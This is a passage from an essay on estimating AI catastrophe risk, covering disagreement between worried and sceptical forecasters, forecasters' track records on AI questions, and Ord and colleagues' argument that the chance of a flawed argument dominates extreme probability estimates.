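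In a follow-up study, the institute chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group ended at about 20% for a catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at about 0.1%, nearly as far apart as they had begun. Each side could describe the other's case, so the disagreement was not mainly due to misunderstanding. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly and that people adapt, and they wanted strong evidence before expecting otherwise. The worried group thought that history would be a poor guide once something more capable than humans arrived. This is the reference-class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised, and more discussion cannot remove it. The two sides also expected fairly similar things over the next few years, so few events before 2030 would show which was right.

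Forecasters' records on nearer-term questions offer some evidence of how reliable their estimates are, and they have erred in both directions. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions, it found that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and other tests. In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. According to Hong and colleagues, a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did.

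The panel overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Putting the panel's figures into a risk model would have more than doubled the estimated chance of success at this step to account for AI, but the trial's main result gave no reason to increase it. This is one comparison, based on few successes, and it doesn't show that forecasters exaggerate AI risks in general. But models of AI misuse take this kind of estimate from experts, and this is one of the few that anyone has checked.

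### When the argument itself is wrong

Every estimate so far depends on an argument being sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this can matter when the estimate is very small.

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's reasoning is correct. The reader also has to allow for the chance that it contains a serious mistake:

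P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, there is still some chance that its argument is flawed. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

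Putting the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong for 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, although lives depend on it. Mistakes also occur where the science is mature. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

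The paper's main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues also mention an error that stood for five years, the neglect of observer selection effects. If Thomas is right that our survival is ordinary evidence, that neglect was not an error and the correction was the mistake, but in either case careful reasoning about the risk was wrong.

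The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have several independent ones. When people feared that a collider might create a black hole, physicists argued that any such hole would evaporate at once. If one somehow lasted, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays have always produced any holes a collider could, and charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. Even if that argument failed, cosmic rays should also have created similar holes in very dense stars, which astronomers can see still exist. If each of the three arguments independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. That figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the arguments are independent.

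Ord and colleagues point out that the formula applies to itself. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken, and that the one in a billion estimate should be taken at face value, should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

The same reasoning reduces very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction with 99% probability. If the argument has a 1 in 5 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the overall probability is about 80%.

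| The argument's estimate | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 5 | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 1 in 5 | 5% | 80% |

A 1 in 5 chance of a flaw in the argument barely changes an estimate of 10%. It changes extreme estimates much more, because they leave far more room for error on one side than on the other. For the overall probability of extinction to stay above 98%, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be below about 1 in 100. That reliability is hard to achieve in an argument about a technology that does not exist yet, since physicists could not achieve it when predicting the yield of a bomb they had designed themselves. An estimate of one in a billion requires even more confidence in the reasoning. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the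 catastrophe would be if the reasoning were wrong, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest figure to estimate.
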